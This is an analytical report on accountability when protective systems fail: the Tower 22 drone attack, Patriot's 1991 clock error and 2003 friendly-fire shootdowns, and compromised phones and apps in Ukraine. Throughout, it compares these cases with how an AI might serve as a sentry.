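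The Navy holds a captain answerable at all times for everything his ship and crew do. The Los Angeles Times (1987) called this "a system that shows no mercy". Nobody told Brindel that his ship had picked up the jet, so the rule can look unfair to him. But he knew at about 20:45 that an Iraqi aircraft was flying an attack profile in his direction, and he had let the gun's fault and the confusion about alert levels continue. The rule gives captains a strong reason to look for such problems before an attack, and it settles in advance who is answerable when sailors die.

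Brindel complained that the inquiry still "didn't go high enough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn’t Go ‘High Enough’*. If the captain is always held responsible, investigators can easily stop with him, even when people above him contributed to the failure.

### Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small American outpost in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. Of the three cases, it is the most like an AI running a protective system, because the watch team could have saved lives just by sounding an alarm. Early on 28 January 2024, a drone flown by an Iranian-backed militia hit the living quarters. It killed three Army reservists from an engineering unit whose job was to strengthen the base's defences: Staff Sergeant William Rivers and Sergeants Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett.

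The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation of the Tower 22 attack, which is more than 4,500 pages long, although the Army had withheld over half of it. Just after 4 a.m. the base received a report that militias were using social media to discuss a drone attack, and the second-in-command told the night crew to "stay vigilant". At 5:30 the crew was watching an American drone return from a surveillance flight. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the American drone and kept its powerful camera on it. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered the base to take cover. The explosion came at 5:35, about four minutes after the object appeared, while most of the 350 troops were asleep.

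An early report, *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan possibly confused* (Martinez, Flaherty and Kingston, 2024), cited two officials who believed that the crew had mistaken the attacker for the returning American drone. The crew later told investigators that they hadn't seen a drone on their screens. They remembered two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The investigators concluded that the crew had failed "to interrogate or assess" the aircraft. The difference matters for an AI because better identification equipment might have prevented confusion between two drones, but it would do little for a crew that never asked what the object was.

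Sources also differ on the number of wounded. The Post reports more than 70, the U.S. Army Reserve reports 47, and officials said at least 40 in the first days. Some of the difference may come from brain injuries that doctors diagnosed later, as often happens after a blast.

The investigators blamed the operations centre's leaders and crews, but also described a watch that was likely to fail. The night crew worked 12-hour shifts and suffered from "cumulative exhaustion". The radars couldn't tell a drone from any other object. An attack was most likely at night, yet an enlisted leader was in charge then instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". They were also poorly trained and confused about who was responsible for what.

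Commanders above the base also failed. Four months before the attack, Army Central, the command for the Middle East, refused Tower 22 a system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. Army Central also refused a better radar. The base had only electronic equipment for jamming or diverting drones. The investigators nevertheless faulted the base's leaders for failing to "visualize risk", and The Post points out that the commanders above them had failed to do so too.

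The Army told Sanders's family that four officers faced disciplinary action. The investigation doesn't name them or give their punishments, so it is unclear whether the Army disciplined anyone at the headquarters that refused the radar.

Sanders's mother, Oneida Oliver-Sanders, said of the crew, "They did have time to alert them to take cover". That seems right, since four minutes is much longer than the few seconds a mortar alarm gives. A standing rule to wake everyone for every unknown object would have saved lives that morning, but whether it would have been a good rule depends on how many unknown objects there were.

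Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a base's radar shows 20 unexplained objects a night, nearly all of them birds, and that an attack drone arrives once in 100 nights. If soldiers take cover for every object, they will have 2,000 alarms for each attack, and after a week they will stop responding. Now suppose that software dismisses 95% of the harmless objects but also 10% of the drones. The base then gets about one false alarm a night, which is bad but perhaps bearable, and the software misses one attack in ten.

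Somebody has to choose that setting. At Tower 22, a tired crew made a similar choice in four minutes, without a clear rule and without feeling that it was theirs to make. With the software, an officer could make it weeks earlier. He would be further from the deaths than the crew was, but he would have fewer excuses for a bad choice because he would have had time to study the figures.

### The counter-drone orders of autumn 2026

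Recent American orders come closest to addressing one part of the Tower 22 story, the refused requests. In a memo dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the memo covers matters such as safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies. It also calls for a single process that would cut security approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks.

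A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". They must report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that coordinates counter-drone work. The correction also rerouted legal reviews, which now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

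Both versions put pressure on the officials who decide what equipment a base gets and how soon it can use it. As Vincent describes them, neither changes who may decide to jam a drone, shoot it down or sound the alarm. If a headquarters refused a request like Tower 22's under such a rule, an outside body would have a record of the refusal, which would make it easier to trace responsibility upwards after an attack. But the rule wouldn't have produced a second air-defence system when the Army had only one to spare. The September memo also concentrates on bases and infrastructure inside the United States, so its effect on an outpost in Jordan is uncertain.

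Recording only the risk of inaction is dangerous because an official then has to explain a refusal, which makes approval safer for his career. But frequency reviews exist partly to stop one transmitter from interfering with another, and Sheffield's own satellite link prevented its warning receiver from detecting signals. Equipment that reaches a base in two weeks but blinds its radar does not protect the base. With a weapon such as the Patriot air-defence system, a hasty approval could also kill friendly pilots. A fairer rule would record harm from approvals as carefully as harm from delays.

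### Where an AI differs from a sentry

Human watchkeepers are most comparable to an AI in how soldiers rely on them. The troops at Tower 22 could sleep because other people were awake, and they could not check the watch for themselves. They would have relied on a program watching the radar in the same way.

The accepted task carries over less neatly. Many sentries never accepted their task in the ordinary sense, because a sergeant ordered them to do it. Article 95 requires only that the accused held the post, and by that standard someone can post an AI too. But a sentry understands the order, knows that people may die if he ignores it, and belongs to an organisation whose rules bind him. An AI may have the job without any of this, so Porter and colleagues would say that it has a task but a person still has the duty.

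The threat of punishment in article 95 helps a tired sentry stay awake at four in the morning. Software doesn't need that threat, and fear of punishment has no obvious counterpart in an AI. Punishment could still work on officers like Brindel, whose failures came mostly before the attack. An officer who expects to lose his career over an untested alarm will probably test it. An army that replaced its sentries with software and also dropped the penalties would lose that incentive.

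After the attack on Tower 22, the Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, added leaders and increased training. An AI would not have tired, so it would have watched the southern approach as closely at the end of a shift as at the start. It could also have followed the returning American drone without losing sight of the other object, if its sensors covered both. The Post reports that the militants may have timed their attack for the drone's landing. They would presumably look for an AI's blind spots too, and any they found would still be there the next night.

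A flaw in the software would also be present at every other base that used it. Human crews tend to fail at different times. Glasgow detected signs of the attack that Sheffield missed, and soon after the strike on Tower 22 another American base shot down a second drone 13 miles away. Identical programs that receive similar data may all make the same mistake at the same time. Armies could reduce this risk by using different systems at different sites, though they would have to pay for more than one.

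The value of a conscience is harder to judge. A sentry who can't stop thinking about the people asleep behind him may raise the alarm on a bare suspicion and accept the ridicule if he is wrong. But the crew at Tower 22 kept quiet, and nothing suggests that they cared too little about their fellow soldiers. Caring didn't help them identify the object or give them the confidence to act. A program with a clear instruction to sound the alarm might have done better without caring at all, at least against attacks its designers had anticipated. A worried human may still be the better guard against an attack that nobody had imagined.

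Conscience also matters after the deaths. Oliver-Sanders said the officials who briefed her family were thorough and forthright about what had gone wrong. If software had misclassified the drone as a bird, an officer would still have had to visit the family and tell them why. He could do that honestly only if someone had kept the program's records and could use them to work out what it had done.

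## Patriot air defence: a missed missile in 1991 and friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Unlike the sentries and warning systems discussed so far, Patriot is a weapon. A battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers, whose missiles destroy aircraft and other missiles in the air. But part of its software has the same functions as a protective system. It tracks objects in the sky, predicts where they will be next and classifies them as threats or not. This software does not launch missiles. Launching is a separate step, which the crew can take by hand or leave to the battery's automatic mode.

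In 1991 Patriot's software missed an incoming missile because of a tracking error, which contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers. In 2003 it misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles, which contributed to the deaths of two British airmen and one American. The software followed rules that people had programmed, so investigators could explain its mistakes better than they could explain those of a neural network.

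### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 97 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, no other attack in the war killed as many Americans. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit that protected the nearby air base, did not fire at the missile.

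A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether a software problem was involved. For its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), GAO interviewed the officials who maintained the software, studied the code and independently checked the Army's explanation.

Patriot had to detect a Scud twice before it could engage it. The radar first detected an object that looked like a Scud. The computer then calculated where a Scud would be at the radar's next scan and marked out an area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could fire. The system filtered out anything outside the gate, even a Scud.

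The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so it reached 36,000 after an hour. The computer converted this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. But a binary computer can't store one tenth exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had only 24 bits to hold the number, so it cut off the remaining digits.

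GAO gives the resulting errors but not the stored number. The errors match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is 838,860 divided by 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.00000009537 of a second. The loss was the same at every tick and always in the same direction, so it grew with running time:

error in seconds = hours running × 36,000 × 0.00000009537

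The last two columns below are GAO's figures, and the formula reproduces the errors.

| Hours running | Clock ticks | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

A third of a second matters because a Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. The distances in the table imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's main text gives a lower speed of 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The conclusion holds at either speed, because the Army also had data on the shift as a share of the gate.

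Those data came from Israel, where crews had attached recorders to their Patriots. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, learned that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Officials there told GAO that the system can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. At that rate, it reaches the limit after 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so on these figures it had been unable to track one for over three days.

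### The warning and the restart

The Project Office released corrected software on 16 February, five days after the Israeli data arrived. On 21 February it sent a message telling Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it didn't specify how many hours counted as very long. Alpha Battery must have begun its final run by 21 February, perhaps on about the day the message went out.

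The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials told GAO that it took time to arrange air and ground transport in a war.

Restarting the system was a remedy that needed no transport. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, and GAO points out that doing it every few hours would have prevented any significant shift. But GAO mentions no advice to restart in its account of the 21 February message, and doesn't report that any such advice reached Alpha Battery before the attack.

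A Scud could arrive while the system is off for a restart. But restarting every eight hours would mean 12 restarts in 100 hours, and at most 18 minutes without cover. Without any restarts, the crew would have no working defence against Scuds for about 80 of those hours. The office could have put "restart every eight hours" in the message it was sending anyway.

It is less certain that a restart would have saved the soldiers, because Patriot would still have had to hit the Scud and stop its warhead. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute about how well Patriot worked in that war. By Porter and colleagues' test, the clock error was a cause of the deaths only if an interceptor would otherwise have stopped the missile. If interceptors had, say, a 40% chance of doing so, the error caused about 11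 of the 28 deaths on average. The people who maintained the software had a duty to give the battery that chance, whether or not an interceptor would have stopped the missile.

### A Tornado labelled as a missile

Twelve years later, in the Iraq War, an American Patriot crew fired because the software showed them a threat that didn't exist. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile destroyed it. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams.

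According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent a friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did.

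The software identified hostile missiles by flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world. A fast jet descending towards its base, and therefore towards the battery, met these criteria. The inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

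The crew had about a minute to decide. They could check the symbol and the result of the IFF query, but the two were not independent, because the missing reply had helped determine the symbol. A missing reply also could not rule out a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

A wider view of the air traffic might also have exposed the mistake, since it would probably have shown a friendly aircraft on its way home. But the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that it fired by itself.) The board also believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it,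 but waiting is frightening when you believe a missile is coming straight at you.

### The transponder that didn't answer

The Tornado's IFF transponder was itself a protective system. The board concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure that didn't trigger the cockpit warning.

Ground crew tested the transponder's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked its switches at the proper times during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. A procedure existed for aircraft flying home without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed. The board also considered the instructions for such flights misleading.

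All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1. The battery's crew had not received the Mode 1 codes, possibly because of the poor communications, so they could query the Tornado only in Mode 4. The board said this made the accident more likely. It may have made no difference that night, though, because a complete power failure in the transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too, and it is unclear from the summary whether the fault affected both modes.

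After the accident, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a ground authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Both are sensible, because people whose lives depend on a protective system need to know when it has stopped working. Neither the Tornado's crew nor the soldiers at Dhahran knew.

### Automation bias as doctrine

The Patriot crew made the check that their equipment allowed, so they don't fit the usual picture of automation bias, in which the operator is lazy or distracted. The Army had made the bias part of their job. According to the Ministry of Defence, it trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on how to spot false alarms.

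This training had a reason. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. It judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews that questioned the software's output on every track might have done worse.

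But Iraq was not firing missiles in large numbers, and coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days. The Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. About 60 Patriot units were on the ground, and the Board reckons they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

A made-up case shows how much this ratio matters. Suppose the software labels one friendly flight in 10,000 as an anti-radiation missile, which makes about four false labels in the war. Suppose also that the enemy fires one real missile of this type at a Patriot battery, and the software recognises it. Then only one label in five is correct. If a real missile would kill four people at the battery and an aircraft carries two, the average cost of each choice is:

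firing: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 deaths

holding fire: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 deaths

Holding fire is better. But if the enemy fires 20 such missiles and the false labels stay at four, about 83% of the labels are correct. Firing then leads to about 0.3 deaths on average and holding fire to about 3.3, so the crew should shoot, even though the symbol on the screen looks the same in both wars.

The answer also depends on who else relies on the battery. If its loss would expose troops to ballistic missiles, so that a hit leads to 12 deaths instead of four, holding fire results in an average of 2.4 deaths even in the first war, and shooting becomes the better choice again. As with the alarm setting at Tower 22, somebody has to work this out beforehand, and again when the conditions change.

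The Board recommended more control by operators, and SpaceNews read its summary as a finding that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. In the Tornado case, though, people already made the final decision. More control would have changed little if they had still seen only the same label and missing reply. The Board seems to have understood this, because it also called for new software, displays and training, and for better data links between air-defence systems.

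### The Navy F/A-18

In April 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, named in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board gives few details of the case in its public summary and warns that such incidents often leave too little data to establish their exact causes.

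In a third incident that spring, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. This led the pilot to mistake the battery for an enemy one and bomb its radar.

### Who knew what

In 2003 the system wrongly identified friendly aircraft as targets, but the crew could at least have refused to fire. At Dhahran the crew had no decision to make, because the system failed to show them the incoming missile.

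This puts more of the responsibility for a missed threat on people far from the battery. The Patriot Project Office knew two weeks before the Dhahran attack that the gate drifted, but officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. Patriot's designers had built it for Europe, where it would face aircraft and cruise missiles and move after a few hours. In Saudi Arabia the batteries generally stayed in one place, which made long runs more likely. Nobody in the office used the Israeli data to calculate when the system would stop tracking Scuds, although this only required dividing one number by another.

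American commanders had portable data recorders but decided not to use them, for fear that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. That fear was reasonable, since a shutdown during an attack could be deadly. But without recordings, the Army had to learn about the drift from the Israelis. GAO doesn't say whether any commander asked what counted as a very long run.

Alpha Battery's operators probably knew the least. At most they had a message about a problem with "very long" run times, with no number of hours. They could have asked for one, but it's hard to blame them for not working out that they had to restart the system within 20 hours.

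In 2003 the knowledge was more scattered. Those who set the classification criteria presumably knew how broad they were. The people who planned the air routes had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' locations or range. The Defense Science Board says Mode 4's poor performance in the war was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper repair. The operators knew that the software had labelled the object a missile and that the object hadn't answered, but not that the Tornado's transponder was broken.

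| | Dhahran, 1991 | Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and software staff | Knew the gate drifted, but did not work out the 20-hour limit | Had used broad missile criteria that were not specific to Iraq |
| Commanders and planners | Had a vague warning and had chosen not to use recorders | Had seen Mode 4 perform badly in exercises, and planned routes without regard to Patriot positions |
| Operators | Had no stated limit on running time | Had a hostile label, no IFF reply and about a minute |
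| What followed | Corrected software, an endurance test and a review of the algorithms | Twelve recommendations from the inquiry, plus three from the reviewing commander |

None of the official documents on these cases mentions any punishment. Someone may still have been punished, because GAO was investigating the software rather than the conduct of individuals, and the full Defense Science Board report is classified. The documents on Patriot mostly describe equipment, procedures and training, whereas the Navy held the captain of USS Stark answerable for a ship whose crew had failed. The Los Angeles Times headline from 1991 blamed the computer, which is accurate only in the sense that the computer caused the miss.

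Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" for the loss of the Tornado. He was probably right about the causes, but people may still have been at fault for some of them. Somebody chose the criteria, and somebody sent a battery to war before its communications equipment arrived. Each may have had a good reason, but the public summary doesn't give enough detail to judge.

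Dhahran looks even less like a responsibility gap. An identifiable office had the relevant measurement, knew the cause and could send a message to every user. Its staff were adapting a system to a threat it had never faced, and they don't seem to have been callous or idle. The Army modified Patriot's software six times between August 1990 and February 1991. But the staff could have foreseen that a crew somewhere would leave its battery on for days, and a clear warning would have taken almost no effort.

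### Misidentification in 2024 and 2026

Militaries have continued to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. In December 2024, an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected.

Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" three American F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran that began that February, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM was still investigating the cause when it released the statement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft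 Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three losses as friendly fire but gives no cause.

CENTCOM's statement doesn't mention Patriot or say what kind of weapon hit the aircraft. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect a Kuwaiti fighter, and CENTCOM declined to comment on that. CENTCOM also hasn't given a cause for the loss of an American F-16 near Oman on 4 December, saying only that it is investigating. Iran's military claims that another American F-16 shot the aircraft down by mistake, according to Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*.

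## Compromised phones and apps in Ukraine: how strong is the evidence that failed protection kills?

The five-step argument depends on an enemy being able to use a breach to kill soldiers, and this report has so far illustrated that step with invented probabilities. The war in Ukraine looks like the best place to find real ones, because soldiers on both sides have carried phones within range of enemy guns since 2014. Officials and security companies have more than once blamed deaths on a hacked or carelessly used device.

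To prove that a breach killed someone, an investigator has to find the breach, show that the enemy used the data to choose or aim a strike, and show that the strike wouldn't have happened otherwise. If the breach cut communications instead of exposing a position, the investigator has to show that a message failed to arrive and that someone died as a result.

### The howitzer app

A gun crew firing at something out of sight has to turn the target's position into an angle and a direction for the barrel. In 2013 Yaroslav Sherstuk, a Ukrainian artillery officer, wrote an Android app that did this for the D-30, a Soviet-designed towed howitzer. He said it cut the time needed from minutes to under 15 seconds and had about 9,000 users.

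In December 2016, the American security company CrowdStrike announced that it had found an infected copy of the app. According to its report *Danger Close* (2016), hackers had hidden a spying program called X-Agent inside the app and spread it on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014. CrowdStrike calls these hackers Fancy Bear and links them to Russian military intelligence. The infected app still worked normally, so a gunner had no obvious reason to suspect it. SecurityWeek reported that the spyware could read his contacts, text messages, call logs and internet data, and work out roughly where his phone was.

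The app was a tool for firing a gun, not a protective system. If any protection failed, it was whatever should have kept infected copies off soldiers' phones. If an AI had been checking those phones, the infected file would have been the threat it missed.

CrowdStrike also said that Ukraine had lost over 80% of its D-30s in two years of war, a larger share than of any other artillery piece, and that the infected app might have contributed. If this had been right, it would have been strong evidence for the five-step argument, because the enemy would have destroyed the guns with the compromised app at a higher rate than any others.

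But CrowdStrike had taken the figure from a Russian blogger, who had cited the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank that publishes yearly estimates of the world's armed forces. The institute rejected this use of its data, according to VOA's *Think Tank*. One of its researchers said its estimate of Ukraine's howitzers had fallen because it had reassessed its figures and reallocated units to the airborne forces. Most of the fall came before the fighting in eastern Ukraine began.

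CrowdStrike revised its report two days after VOA published this. It replaced the 80% with a new IISS estimate that Ukraine had lost 15% to 20% of its pre-war D-30s in combat, not counting a naval infantry battalion that the Russians had captured in Crimea. VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017) adds that the company deleted the comparison with other guns and the sentence suggesting the app may have contributed to the losses. CrowdStrike stood by its finding that Fancy Bear had put spyware in the app. The company's original blog post still has the 80% figure, below a correction.

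A loss of 15% to 20% is not evidence of spyware without a comparison, because armies lose howitzers in any artillery war. CCDCOE's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, puts the loss of D-30s at around 20% and the loss of all Ukrainian artillery at around 50%. If both figures were right, the guns whose crews used the app were lost at a lower rate than the rest, which would be unexpected if the app had been used to track them. But the 50% figure also appeared in CrowdStrike's original report, credited to the same blogger, so it is probably no more reliable than the 80% figure.

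The dates don't fit well either. CrowdStrike pointed to the heavy attacks of July and August 2014, and CyberScoop mentions more than 120 Russian artillery strikes between 9 July and 5 September. The infected app appeared on the forums only in late 2014. It can't have helped aim shells that landed months earlier unless an earlier copy circulated privately, and nobody seems to have found one.

Ukraine's defence ministry denied that hacking had caused the losses. In a statement quoted by Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense ministry denies reports of alleged artillery losses*, it said that the losses were far smaller than reported and "have nothing to do with the stated cause". As quoted, the ministry didn't deny that an infected app existed, and it gave no evidence about what did cause the losses. A ministry at war also has good reason to play down its artillery losses. Pavlo Narozhnyy, a technical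 adviser to the army, told VOA that he knew hundreds of gunners and none had told him of a D-30 lost to hacking. This is weak evidence because a crew under fire can't tell whether the enemy found it with a drone or through a crew member's phone.

The technical objections are more serious. Jeffrey Carr, a cyberwarfare consultant, noted that the spyware didn't use GPS, according to SecurityWeek's *Experts Doubt Russia Used Malware to Track Ukrainian Troops*. It could only infer a position from nearby phone masts. If a mast serves phones within five kilometres, the gun could be anywhere in nearly 80 square kilometres. According to CCDCOE's summary, the app most probably couldn't have supplied everything the gunners needed, and they also had to use drones. Still, a drone crew that knows which 80 square kilometres to search should find a battery sooner than one searching the whole front. The spyware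 might therefore have helped, but the drone might also have found the battery without it.

Carr also doubted that the infected copy ever reached a soldier's phone, because each user had to contact Sherstuk personally for an activation code. But a soldier could presumably have downloaded an infected copy from a forum and then asked for a code as usual. Carr was right, though, that CrowdStrike had not checked any Ukrainian gunners' tablets, so it couldn't say whether any were infected.

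Who planted the spyware is also disputed. CrowdStrike believed that only Fancy Bear used X-Agent, while Carr said that others had obtained its source code. This dispute matters much more for deciding whom to accuse than for deciding whether the spyware killed anybody.

The evidence therefore shows that somebody put spyware into a copy of a Ukrainian artillery app. Hungarian researchers at a separate organisation, Crysys, also analysed the malware. It is uncertain whether the malware sent back any gunner's location, and no public evidence shows that Russian gunners used such data. MITRE's *X-Agent for Android* (2017), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, states only that the malware "reportedly" retrieved general location data. Armada International's *68 Guns*, an article in a defence trade magazine, gives the corrected loss figure but still calls it "all but certain"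 that X-Agent helped the Russians target the guns, and offers no new evidence.

### Makiivka

By contrast, nobody doubts that soldiers died at Makiivka. Russia had housed a battalion of newly mobilised men from the Samara region in a vocational school in this Russian-occupied town, and Ukrainian rockets destroyed the school around midnight on New Year's Eve 2022. Russia's defence ministry blamed the strike on soldiers' widespread use of phones despite a ban, and said this had let Ukraine determine the building's coordinates, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities blame Makiivka strike on soldiers' cell phone use* (2023).

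This could be true without any hacking, because a phone transmits whenever it contacts a mast, and a large cluster of phones in a school over the New Year holiday might well attract attention. The ban was a simple form of protection that depended on every soldier obeying it.

The number of dead is still disputed. Three groups of journalists and researchers counted them by name, mostly from obituaries, funeral notices and other public posts. Their counts appear in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC News Russian identifies 92 Russian servicemen killed in attack on Makiivka* (2023), Conflict Intelligence Team's *What happened in Makiivka on January 1, 2023* (2023) and RFE/RL's *'We Are Waiting For You'* (2023).

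| Who counted | Date in 2023 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Russian defence ministry | 2 January | 63 |
| Russian defence ministry | 4 January | 89 |
| Ukrainian military | Early January | Up to 400, with 300 wounded |
| BBC News Russian, via Novaya Gazeta Europe | 25 January | 92 named, at least 16 more missing |
| Conflict Intelligence Team | 29 January | 96 named, 43 more missing |
| RFE/RL | April | At least 140 named, 21 more missing |

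Nobody has independently verified the Ukrainian figure. But a woman who lost her brother told RFE/RL that officers in Makiivka had given her father a figure of 370. This is hearsay, though the officers were in a position to know. She also said that the families had been told not to publish obituaries, so any count based on obituaries is probably too low.

Phones could explain how Ukraine found the school, which is a separate question from why so many men died in it. The journalist Victoria Kim reported that Russian soldiers' use of open phone lines had often revealed their positions. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a New York Times report that Ukraine tracked a Russian general through an insecure phone and killed him. But a Telegram channel quoted by Meduza (2023) claimed that local residents had acted as spotters, though neither side confirmed this. Conflict Intelligence Team, a group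 that investigates the war from public sources, thinks Ukraine could hardly have missed so many troops in one building 14 kilometres from the front. The troops' commanders had done nothing to hide or disperse them.

Phones can't explain the scale of the deaths. The whole battalion slept in one three-storey building, and pro-Russian bloggers said its ammunition and fuel were there too, against regulations. Britain's defence ministry saw a "realistic possibility" that ammunition stored near the troops had exploded, according to Ukrinform's *Incident in Makiivka highlights unprofessional practices of Russian army*. Estimates of the battalion's size range from 120 to 600. If commanders had spread a battalion of 400 evenly over 20 buildings, a strike on one would have put 20 men at risk instead of 400, regardless of how many used their phones.

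The commanders could also have expected the ban to fail. If each of 400 men has a 1% chance of switching on his phone on New Year's Eve, independently of the others, the chance that every phone stays off is 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 2%. For a group of 20, it is about 82%. One phone might not give a building away, but a commander who relies on hundreds of homesick conscripts all obeying the ban is taking a large risk with their lives.

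The ministry's explanation also served its own interests, since it blamed junior soldiers, many of them dead. Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 4, 2023* (2023) calls it a clear attempt to blame mobilised men, and quotes a Russian military blogger who instead blamed "the negligence of the commanders". The soldiers may still have broken the rule, but the commanders would be at fault for the crowding and the ammunition either way. The ministry did promise to hold the responsible officials to account. President Putin reportedly ordered an inquiry with results due by 6 January, but Conflict Intelligence Team had found no published results by the end of that month.

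### The Viasat attack

The Viasat breach itself is well established. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's military and many civilians used it. The hackers broke into the part of the network that managed customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May.

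The effect on the military is much less clear, and the most prominent conflicting statements come from the same official. Victor Zhora, then deputy head of Ukraine's agency for secure communications, said in March 2022 that the attack had caused a huge loss of communications at the beginning of the war. In September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that it hadn't done much harm to military communications, because the forces relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite network as a backup.

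Perhaps he meant only that the satellite network itself was a huge loss. A government also has reasons to stress the damage while it is asking for equipment, and to play it down later so that the enemy doesn't learn what worked. To tie a death to the attack, someone would have to find a unit that urgently needed to send or receive a message that day, had no landline or radio that could carry it, and lost soldiers as a result. Such a unit may have existed, but few people would have been keeping records that could prove it on the first day of an invasion.

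### Strikes on assembled troops, 2024 and 2025

Two later strikes are better documented, but neither is known to have involved a breach. In February 2024 a missile hit Russian troops who had lined up on a training ground near Trudivske, in the Donetsk region, to await a senior commander. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *List of 68 Russian servicemen killed in Donetsk missile strike* (2024) reports that a member of their brigade confirmed a list of more than 60 dead. A drone, an informant or a phone could have revealed their position, but so many died because somebody had gathered them in the open within range of the missile.

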